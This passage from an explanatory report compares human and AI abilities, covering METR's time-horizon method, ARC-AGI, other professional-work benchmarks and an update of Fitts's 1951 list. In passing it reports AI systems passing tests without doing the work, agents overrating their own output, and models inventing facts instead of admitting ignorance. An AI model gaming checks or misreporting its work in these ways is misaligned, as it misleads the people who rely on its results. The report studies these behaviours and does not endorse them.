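Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, since a task of length h has a success probability of 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80 per cent it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

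A model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2025, the horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. Putting both values into the formula determines the whole curve and gives a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

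| Time a person takes | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

Opus 4.5 can do an hour's programming if half the attempts have to succeed, but not if four-fifths do. As with the insurer's claims, which success rate to require depends on how serious a failure would be. METR does not report a horizon for 99 per cent, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

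This comparison is more lenient toward people than toward the machine, because METR counts a person's time only when the attempt succeeds. The horizon therefore leaves out how often professionals fail at a five-hour task, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was half as reliable as a person at such tasks.

The professionals also start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who already knew the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long expert work takes. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

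An AI system with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of a given length may reliably succeed at some of them and reliably fail at others. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if attempts were independent. A single horizon therefore averages over easy and hard tasks, as the machine's average error rate did for the insurance claims.

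### The software around the model

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to receive tasks, run programs and keep track of its work. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and users work with the whole. They acknowledge that this has the awkward effect of making the intelligence attributed to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

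METR measured this effect when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used alternative. METR (2026) reported five models' results on the original tasks under both when it announced a larger set of tasks in January. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 and Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria when METR compared them task by task.

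Neither harness was designed to favour a particular model, so a harness that a developer builds for its own model might produce a larger difference. People who take a test also have a kind of harness, such as a search engine, a notebook and a familiar keyboard. A report that a model beat people is incomplete unless it describes the harness on each side.

### Where the time horizon stops working

METR's method needs tasks that the best systems often fail, and METR is running out of them. The original set had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with a set of 228, which raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured times from professionals, and the rest had estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours.

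Longer tasks take more work to add because people have to do them. About four people typically attempt each task, so timing a single 30-hour task would take around 120 hours of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to go beyond the current 30 hours.

With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move a strong model's score a long way. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours 8 minutes on the original tasks, and from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes on the new ones. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15 per cent that are public. Models can learn published tasks during training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Several of the public tasks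 involved improving a program's performance, which Opus 4.6 was particularly good at.

Short tasks cause a different problem, because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy ones and the formula can fit such failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The reasonable alternative curves METR tried lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and doubled some 80 per cent horizons.

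The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that four out of five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks labeled as longest are likely to be shorter than their labels, because overestimated tasks tend to end up in that group. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

When METR replaced the tasks, scores changed even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program contained errors, or a system could pass the test without doing the work. Within a year, METR had corrected or discarded two-fifths of the original tasks, although for 13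 of them it changed only the estimate of how long a person takes.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This was fourteen months after the method first appeared and a little over three months after METR enlarged its task set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of 6 October 2026, METR's page had not been updated since.

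A tester can roughly estimate how long models will take to reach such a limit by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings between the best current horizon and the ceiling. METR's January figures put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Reaching 16 hours, or 960 minutes, means tripling the horizon, which takes about 1.6 doublings, or 141 days. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, and the warning came 140 days later. The margins of error are wide, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a test that seems to have plenty of room may have only a few months left.

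### Whether human time measures difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. But *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems can fail at simple spatial reasoning that people do at a glance, and can quickly finish tasks that would take a person an extremely long time. The time a person needs therefore cannot fully account for a machine's progress.

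Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's own data. They used AI systems' successes and failures on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each one was for AI, then compared these estimates with the time people needed. The two agree well over the whole range, but among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI.

A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look equally large on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which allows for the flat stretch, predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula. The advantage came mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so it makes little difference for the strongest systems. Their analysis doesn't contradict the overall exponential growth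 in horizons. But nobody knows whether another flat or steep stretch lies beyond 30 hours, so a trend measured on shorter tasks may not carry over to projects that take people weeks.

### A test built around a human advantage

METR chose its tasks to resemble useful work. Other testers have looked for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, and Burnell and colleagues recommend including some of these in any test of general ability. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known example. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, so training on large amounts of text helps a machine little.

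This advantage lasted about five years. Researchers at New York University found that people solved 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles on average. In 2024 the language model GPT-4o still solved only about 5 per cent of a similar set. That December an early version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the organisers' spending limit, and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing. The human and machine scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is approximate.

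ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder version in March 2025. The foundation had tested more than 400 members of the public, who solved 60 per cent of the puzzles on average, while the leading AI systems scored in the low single figures. In February 2026, less than a year after the release, ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, above the human average.

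At least two people solved each puzzle in the second version, so people score 100 per cent if a puzzle counts as solved when anyone in the group finds the answer. An employer who hires one person gets something closer to the 60 per cent.

A test of this kind also exaggerates the human lead when it first appears, because its makers look for puzzles that current machines fail and discard the ones that machines solve. The low first scores show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is in ordinary work. Publishing the test then shows developers where to improve.

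### Surges or steady improvement

How suddenly a human advantage ends matters to workers as much as when it ends. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on tasks of every length. MIT FutureTech's notice of the study's first results, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), warns that workers could be caught unprepared if surges like those METR had found in software occurred throughout the economy.

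The effect of a small improvement in the machine depends on how steeply METR's curve of success against task length falls. If it falls sharply, the machine starts to succeed on tasks that were just beyond its reach, whereas if the curve is nearly flat, success rises a little on tasks of every length.

Mertens and colleagues took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, choosing ones where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote realistic examples of these tasks and had 41 models answer them. Workers with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. A score of 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements without editing, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

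The curve was much flatter than METR's. With each tenfold increase in the time a task took people, the log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way. A tenfold increase would reduce a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent on the flatter curve and about 34 per cent on the steeper one.

On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate also rose steadily, from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, they would succeed at 88 to 97 per cent of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a particularly fast scenario, because the growth in computing may slow.

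The result again depended on the standard. Across all models, 60 per cent of answers were at least minimally acceptable, 49.7 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. A manager who wants a usable draft would list a task under machines, while one who wants to improve on existing staff would list the same task under humans.

Time horizons are a poor measure when success falls this slowly as tasks get longer. A small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length, so Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of task completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That seems faster than METR's trend, but the best models never reached 80 per cent success on tasks longer than about five minutes over the same period. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates.

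The notice's title overstates the disagreement with METR. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite solution, while the MIT tasks are broader written work with no single right answer. Machines may well improve abruptly at the software problems and gradually at the written work. Mertens and colleagues checked whether errors in their estimates of task length could explain the difference, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large.

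The difference in scoring is harder to dismiss. METR's scoring program rejects a solution that fails its checks, while a person reading a plausible answer may not notice a mistake, especially in long or technical work. This would flatten the curve if people missed more mistakes in longer tasks. The researchers also asked the models to answer in no more than 700 words, gave them all the information they needed, and left out work that involves opening files or going back and forth with colleagues. These choices probably remove part of what makes long tasks difficult.

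No people did the tasks alongside the models, either. Evaluators compared the models' output with what they imagined an "average worker" would produce, so the study measures whether experienced workers would accept a machine's output, not whether a person would have done better. It is therefore a weaker test of comparative ability than METR's, but it covers far more of the economy.

The two patterns call for different ways of keeping a list current. Where success jumps, as it may in programming, a list-maker can name a task and test each new model on it, because the entry will probably be clearly right or clearly wrong. Where success rises gradually, by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, as Mertens and colleagues found, no single model overturns the entry. The designer needs to set a threshold beforehand, like the insurer's 5 per cent error rate, and measure new models against it on the organisation's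 own work.

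## The eleven statements of 1951 against recent measurements

An error rate on a particular job can show whether a person or a machine should do it, but the 1951 statements are much broader. Before testing one, a researcher has to decide what result would prove it wrong. The statement may then hold, hold only under certain conditions, or be wrong now because machines do better at something it credited to humans. Some of the wording is too vague to support any of these conclusions.

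Fitts and his colleagues compared people with whichever machine did each job best, such as an autopilot for quick responses and a computer for arithmetic. A fair update should do the same. But many organisations now buy one language model for a wide range of work, and a language model is worse than the equipment of 1951 at several jobs in the machine column. A designer who reads only that machines are better at repetitive tasks could give such a task to the wrong kind of machine.

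### Detecting faint signals

The wire in the 1951 example spans about 0.8 seconds of arc at a quarter of a mile, less than a thirtieth of the width of one light-sensitive cone at the centre of the eye. People see it because it slightly darkens a whole line of cones. A camera can match this with a long enough lens. With a focal length of one metre and pixels 0.004 millimetres wide, the wire's image would be about one pixel across, ignoring blur.

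In a stricter test in 2016, the physicist Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues sent single photons, the smallest possible amounts of light, into people's eyes during one of two short intervals and asked them to choose which. The observers were right in 51.6 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and in 60 per cent of the trials where they felt most confident. The best superconducting detectors register more than nine photons in ten, but they have to be within a few degrees of absolute zero. Laboratory microphones can likewise pick up sounds too quiet for anyone to hear.

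Machines are therefore now better than people at this task, at least when somebody has pointed the instrument in the right direction. A human lookout still has a wider view and does not need cooling.

### Perceiving patterns

Fitts's group meant recognising the same thing under changed conditions. By the time de Winter and Dodou wrote, computers could sometimes do this better than people when the things were faces. Recent tests mostly involve harder material.

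Some of these scores are rising very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 model, includes a test of turning images of printed string quartets into musical notation. Astra scored 0.84, where 1 is a perfect transcription, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only eight weeks earlier, scored 0.19. Astra also located the right item on a crowded computer screen 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with Sol's 76.9 per cent. Reasoning over professional documents is more difficult. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found that Astra met every criterion in only 31 per cent of its attempts on a test of this skill. None of these results includes a human score, so they show how fast machines are improving but not whether they outperform people.

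The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three models produced for design assignments that professionals had completed for clients. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, made a much better ring than earlier models had, but its prongs were crude on close inspection. Another client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed.

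These failures could come from poor perception or poor execution, since a model might notice a bad prong and be unable to fix it. They still suggest that people are better at keeping a three-dimensional object consistent from every side. The statement holds for that task, but probably no longer holds for recognising familiar things or reading clear print.

### Improvising

Testing flexible procedures requires work that has no written procedure, and freelance projects come fairly close. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt projects that professionals had already completed, including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Three evaluators compare each agent's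 work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By the middle of 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. (The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent.) If the projects behave like a random sample, the margin of error for Fable 5 runs from about 11 to 20 per cent. Its exact lead is therefore uncertain, but professionals clearly did better on most projects.

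Better models account for only part of this rise. The first agents had 30 dollars per project, while Fable 5 had 150 dollars and up to 24 hours. The testers also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the money ran out. They found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The models succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer. This agrees better with the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found than with METR's steep one. The models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. A designer therefore cannot protect the human part of the work just by keeping the long jobs for people.

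The index leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with a client, so it doesn't test how well anyone copes when the client changes his mind. People may have their largest advantage there. On the other hand, evaluators know which work is the professional's, and this could bias them against the machine.

On tests with a fixed correct result, models often complete most of a task but not all of it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks agents on 122 long professional tasks. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4 per cent of the possible credit but passed only 45.9 per cent of the tasks.

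The statement on improvising still holds for whole freelance projects done to a professional standard. The evidence is a few months old, and Scale Labs' ranking does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the best current score may well be higher than 15.8 per cent.

### Long-term memory and recall

Disks and databases long ago overtook people at storing large amounts of information. Recalling the relevant facts at the right time is a separate ability. Language models do it by looking for a fact in text they have been given or by producing it from what they learned in training.

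OpenAI tests the first with very long conversations that contain eight similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. In conversations of roughly 400,000 to 750,000 words, Astra scored 96.3 per cent and Sol 73.8 per cent. In conversations about half as long, Astra scored 100 per cent. Nobody could do this from memory after one reading, although a person could do it by searching the text.

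GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, tests facts that a model absorbed in training. Astra answered 96 per cent correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page that also describes the company's other tests, gives 65 per cent for experts with PhDs and 34 per cent for skilled non-experts with web access. Those human scores are for a larger set of questions. The makers chose the 198 partly because experts had answered them correctly, so experts would probably score above 65 per cent on them. The questions also require reasoning, so they are an imperfect test of recall.

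The weakness of language models is that they invent facts. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, 14 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate only from the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, as the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 50 per cent would mean 20 wrong answers and 20 admissions of ignorance.

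People also misremember with confidence, so without a human score on the same questions, the 50 per cent does not prove that people would do better. It is a reason for designers to supply the documents and check the answer against them. Machines now surpass people in the amount stored and in finding facts in a given text, which reverses the 1951 statement on those two points. A controller who says "I don't know" may still have an advantage over a model that makes up an altitude.

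### Inductive reasoning

Puzzles in which the solver has to find a rule from a few examples are the obvious test, and people have lost their lead on them. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95 per cent on the second set of ARC-AGI puzzles, far above the public's average. The third set replaces the grids with small interactive environments that the solver has to explore without instructions. Astra's score there depends on the harness. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that a custom adapter made its score nearly perfect.

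The puzzles always have a tidy rule, but real observations may not. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes GeneBench, a set of genetics analyses in which the data may contain errors and hidden causes that distort the result. Many of the tasks match projects that take experts several days. On the later GeneBench Pro, Astra scored 37.1 per cent, up from Sol's 32.3 per cent. OpenAI gives no score for experts, so the results don't show whether they do better. But the contrast with 95 per cent on the puzzles shows how much the answer depends on the kind of observations.

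A test of the ability to form new principles, as Einstein did, would need many cases and a record of who contributed what. A score on prepared questions cannot replace it. The statement no longer holds for small, clean problems, where machines now do better than people. These measurements don't settle whether it still holds for noisy data and new scientific principles.

### Judgment

"Judgment" covers so much that a tester has to choose something people with good judgment do that can be scored. Forecasting is a good choice because events eventually show who was right.

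The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a tournament called ForecastBench, reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

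The gap is small. Without the institute's adjustment for difficulty, a forecaster whose confidence is always justified would score about 0.081 by being 91 per cent sure each time, and about 0.101 by being 89 per cent sure. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Because the gap is small and the result is a year old, it cannot establish who is ahead today.

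Results differ for professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations, supplied by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Professionals in the same field compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model won or tied a little under half the comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent.

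Counting ties as successes inflates the model's score, since a machine exactly as good as the expert would score above 50 per cent. But GPT-5.5 lost 15.1 per cent of the comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up at least 69.8 per cent (84.9 − 15.1). A more serious concern is that OpenAI made both the model and the test, and announced the result.

That figure appears to be out of date already, but more recent results no longer include people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only a rating from Artificial Analysis, which has models compete against each other on the same tasks. The ratings work like those in chess. If one model is D points ahead, it should win a share of comparisons equal to:

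1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Sol's rating was 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which corresponds to winning about 81 per cent of the time. Sol would therefore probably do better than GPT-5.5 against professionals too, although a win over GPT-5.5 does not show that Sol would beat an accountant. The current version of the scale uses one of DeepSeek's models, fixed at 1600 points, as its reference, so it does not show a human level. Newer models do not always rate higher. Artificial Analysis put Astra about 45 points below Sol, so Sol's work should win about 56 in 100 comparisons with Astra's.

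Replacing the professional judges with AI also has drawbacks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value of AI work by having a small Google model compare each result with the expert's. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but badly overestimated the newest ones. Part of the reason is that checking a 3D design means opening it in the right program and inspecting it, which AI agents do poorly. An AI judge is therefore more trustworthy for choosing between models than for deciding whether to replace a person.

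Scores on the two tests of professional work are far apart, at 84.9 per cent and 15.8 per cent. The scores come from different models, but the tests also differ. GDPval tasks are well specified and mostly result in documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the freelance projects include animation and 3D design and are often much longer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think progress on both will go along with real usefulness, but they say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. Someone has already gathered the files and decided what needs doing, which also takes judgment.

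Law shows the same division. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports a comparison by the evaluation company Vals AI in which lawyers and AI tools wrote legal research reports. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69 per cent, ChatGPT scored 74 per cent and the best specialised tool scored 78 per cent. Critics objected that Vals AI had left out several of the most widely used products. Chris Kercher, a litigator whose firm has junior lawyers check drafts written by AI, told Kahn he thought it still took experience to tell whether an argument would persuade a particular judge. Researchers could test this by having lawyers and models predict the rulings of named judges.

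The 1951 statement that people surpass machines in judgment is too vague to call true or false. Going by OpenAI's figures, machines now do better than people at well-specified office work. In forecasting, the best people were narrowly ahead of machines in October 2025.

### Speed and smooth force

People do not react faster than they did in 1951, while an ordinary electronic controller can respond in thousandths of a second. Machines built for the purpose can also apply the same large force repeatedly without tiring, so the statement holds for them.

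The 1951 statement that machines surpass people in responding quickly to control signals does not hold for language models. An agent that operates a computer views a screenshot, clicks or types, then views a new one. OpenAI estimated by simulation that Astra would need about 40 minutes for each of a set of computer tasks, down from 75 for Sol. The Center for AI Safety listed testing a real-time game by playing it among the freelance jobs still out of reach. An engineer who replaced an autopilot with a language model would lose the quick response that machines already had in 1951.

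Applying force is different from handling objects. A machine presses or lifts smoothly when the object and its position are known, but a warehouse contains soft bags, odd shapes and things wedged behind other things. In May 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses, at a speed similar to its employees'. When the robot cannot move an item, it calls for a person. Amazon was describing its own product, but the description is useful because it acknowledges that the robot could not handle the other quarter.

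Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect such a gap, but the 1951 statement does not mention it. The large tests of professional work don't measure it, because they cover work done on a computer. Scale Labs says it excluded projects with physical labour. A designer allocating work in a warehouse or a kitchen therefore has to test the robot on the actual objects.

### Repetitive, routine work

A conventional program treats the last item in a batch exactly as it treated the first. Language models can handle routine work that nobody could program before, but they are somewhat less consistent.

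OpenAI's finance team used its Codex software to review 24,771 US tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. OpenAI gives no error rate, but if, for example, the software made one mistake per hundred forms, the team would have to find about 248 mistakes. A language model may not repeat a mistake in the same way on the next form, whereas an error in a conventional program usually repeats, which makes it more damaging but easier to trace.

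AutomationBench tests business workflows, such as moving information between a company's applications, which are typical routine work. OpenAI reports scores of 41.4 per cent for Astra and 18.1 per cent for Sol. Artificial Analysis gives them 69 and 60 per cent on its own version, which credits each objective completed without breaking a rule. All of these scores would be too low for conventional software such as a payroll program.

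Exact copying is an even simpler case, and a tape recorder could already do it in 1951. In July 2025 researchers at Chroma, a database company, asked language models to reproduce sequences that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a slightly different word somewhere in the middle. Accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer. Those models are now old, and Astra's perfect score on reproducing replies from long conversations suggests that the newest ones copy much better.

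One solution is to have the language model write an ordinary program that does the repeating. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 can write and run such small programs while it works. The 1951 statement holds for fixed programs and specialised machines, but for a language model only where it can pass the repetition to one of them.

### Brief storage and complete erasure

This statement is partly about forgetting, so a test should give someone a series of changing values and check whether old values reappear in their answers.

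Ordinary computer memory can erase information completely, because a program that writes a new altitude over an old one can no longer read the old one. A language model keeps everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and any of it can influence the next answer. Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun measured this effect in *Unable to Forget* (2025). They gave models a stream of updates to the same set of items and then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of earlier updates rose, and the mistakes were typically values that a later update had replaced. Instructions to ignore the earlier text helped only a little.

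A controller who gives one aircraft the previous one's altitude makes much the same mistake. The newest models may do better, since their scores on long conversations have risen so much. But developers are mostly working on making models retain more information. In Codex, Astra can now keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier text. OpenAI introduced this because summarising a long session could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed.

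A designer can still completely erase the previous case from a language model by starting a new session with no saved notes. For an air-traffic job, that would mean starting a new session for each aircraft and supplying only the current values. The statement holds for ordinary computers, and for language models if the surrounding software does the erasing.

### Deductive reasoning and computation

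Machines have moved much further ahead on the hardest tasks this statement covers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Astra solved 97.6 per cent of them in September 2026, up from Sol's 83 per cent in July. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. In a newly published result, OpenAI says that Astra helped reduce it to 186.

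These results go beyond the exhaustive deduction that the 1951 report described, because there are far too many possible deductions to search and a model has to find a promising route among them. It can make mistakes, so its proofs need checking. An earlier model, an internal version of GPT-5.5, found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern when a large network must contain some regular pattern. Mathematicians could trust the proof because Lean had verified it. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, much like the deductive machine Fitts and his colleagues had in mind.

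Language models compare worst with old machines at plain arithmetic. UNIVAC, a commercial computer first delivered in 1951, multiplied eleven-digit numbers in about two thousandths of a second. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, working without a calculator or written steps, got only 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right. Later models write out their working and do far better, but they still produce digits by prediction, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Few people could do these multiplications in their heads, so this weakness doesn't move arithmetic back to the human side of the list.

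Tools close most of this gap. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Sol scored 70.6 per cent by itself and 83.4 per cent when it could run Python programs. The statement holds more strongly than in 1951 if a language model can use a calculator or a program when the answer must be exact.

### Many things at once

People still attend to about one demanding problem at a time, while software can run as many copies as there are computers for.

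GPT-5.6 has a setting called ultra that runs four agents at once and combines their results. It raised Sol's score from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent on a test of command-line work, from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent on hard web research, and from 71.2 to 74.3 per cent on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reports that the results also came sooner but took more computing. Gains of two or three points are modest for four times as many agents, so the main benefit of working in parallel seems to be speed.

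A team of people can also divide up a problem, and it has the same difficulty combining the parts. But the 1951 statement compares one operator with one machine, and it holds for that comparison. The practical limit is now often how much of the agents' output a person can read. Astra can send its user a question and continue with other parts of the work while it waits, but this helps only if the user answers.

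### The verdicts

Several of these verdicts depend on one model's score in one month, while others depend on physics or on the limits of human attention and are much less likely to change. The table lists the machine and date for each verdict.

| Statement of 1951 | Verdict | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| People: detecting faint signals | Reversed | Cooled photon detectors, compared with a human test of 2016 |
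| People: perceiving patterns | Holds for consistent 3D work, probably not for familiar objects or clear print | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, mid-2026 |
| People: improvising | Holds for most whole freelance projects | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 |
| People: long-term storage and recall | Reversed, except perhaps for admitting ignorance | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026; Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| People: inductive reasoning | Reversed for small puzzles, open for noisy data and new principles | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
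| People: judgment | Too vague as written; reversed for well-specified office work, a narrow human lead in forecasting | GPT-5.5, April 2026; GPT-4.5, October 2025 |
| Machines: quick response and smooth force | Holds for purpose-built machines, not for language models or for handling varied objects | Electronic controllers; Amazon's Vulcan, May 2025 |
| Machines: repetitive, routine tasks | Holds for fixed programs, less reliably for language models | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
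| Machines: brief storage and erasure | Holds for ordinary memory, and for language models only if other software clears the text | Language models of mid-2025 |
| Machines: deduction and computation | Holds, with tools for exact arithmetic | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Machines: many things at once | Holds | GPT-5.6 Sol with four agents, July 2026 |

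## Controlled experiments: what happens when work is divided

The verdicts on the 1951 statements mostly come from testing people and machines separately. Designers also need to know what happens when the two share a job, and separate tests cannot show this because each side changes what the other has to do. Researchers can study it by having the same people do a job several times with the work divided differently each time, or by giving each division to a different group.

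### Who steers and who presses

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested the 1951 list in a controlled experiment at Delft University of Technology. Their task imitated blending, in which a worker grinds a damaged patch off a surface such as a fan blade without cutting into the sound metal around it. Participants held a tool on the end of a robot arm and pressed it against black rectangles on a screen until the rectangles faded. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to a force of 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms. Pressing outside the rectangles, which Mol and colleagues call overblending, created new damage.

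The job had two parts, steering the tool and pressing it down. Either the person or the robot could do each part, which gave four arrangements. When the robot did both, the person watched and pushed a button if it strayed. Each of the 26 participants did five trials of each arrangement, in an order that varied between participants.

A designer following the 1951 list would have the robot press and the person steer. The list puts applying force smoothly and precisely in the machine column. It does not mention positioning, so Mol and colleagues based the case for human steering on people's strengths in perception, judgment and adaptability, which a worker uses to decide where to grind.

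| Who steers | Who presses | Time (seconds) | Overblending (points) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Sense of autonomy (1 to 21) | Usefulness (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 | 0 | 24 | 20.5 | 0.18 |
| Person | Robot | 113 | 21 | 29 | 18.5 | 1.04 |
| Robot | Person | 109 | 12,368 | 66 | 6.5 | −0.01 |
| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | 91 | 5,269 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.66 |

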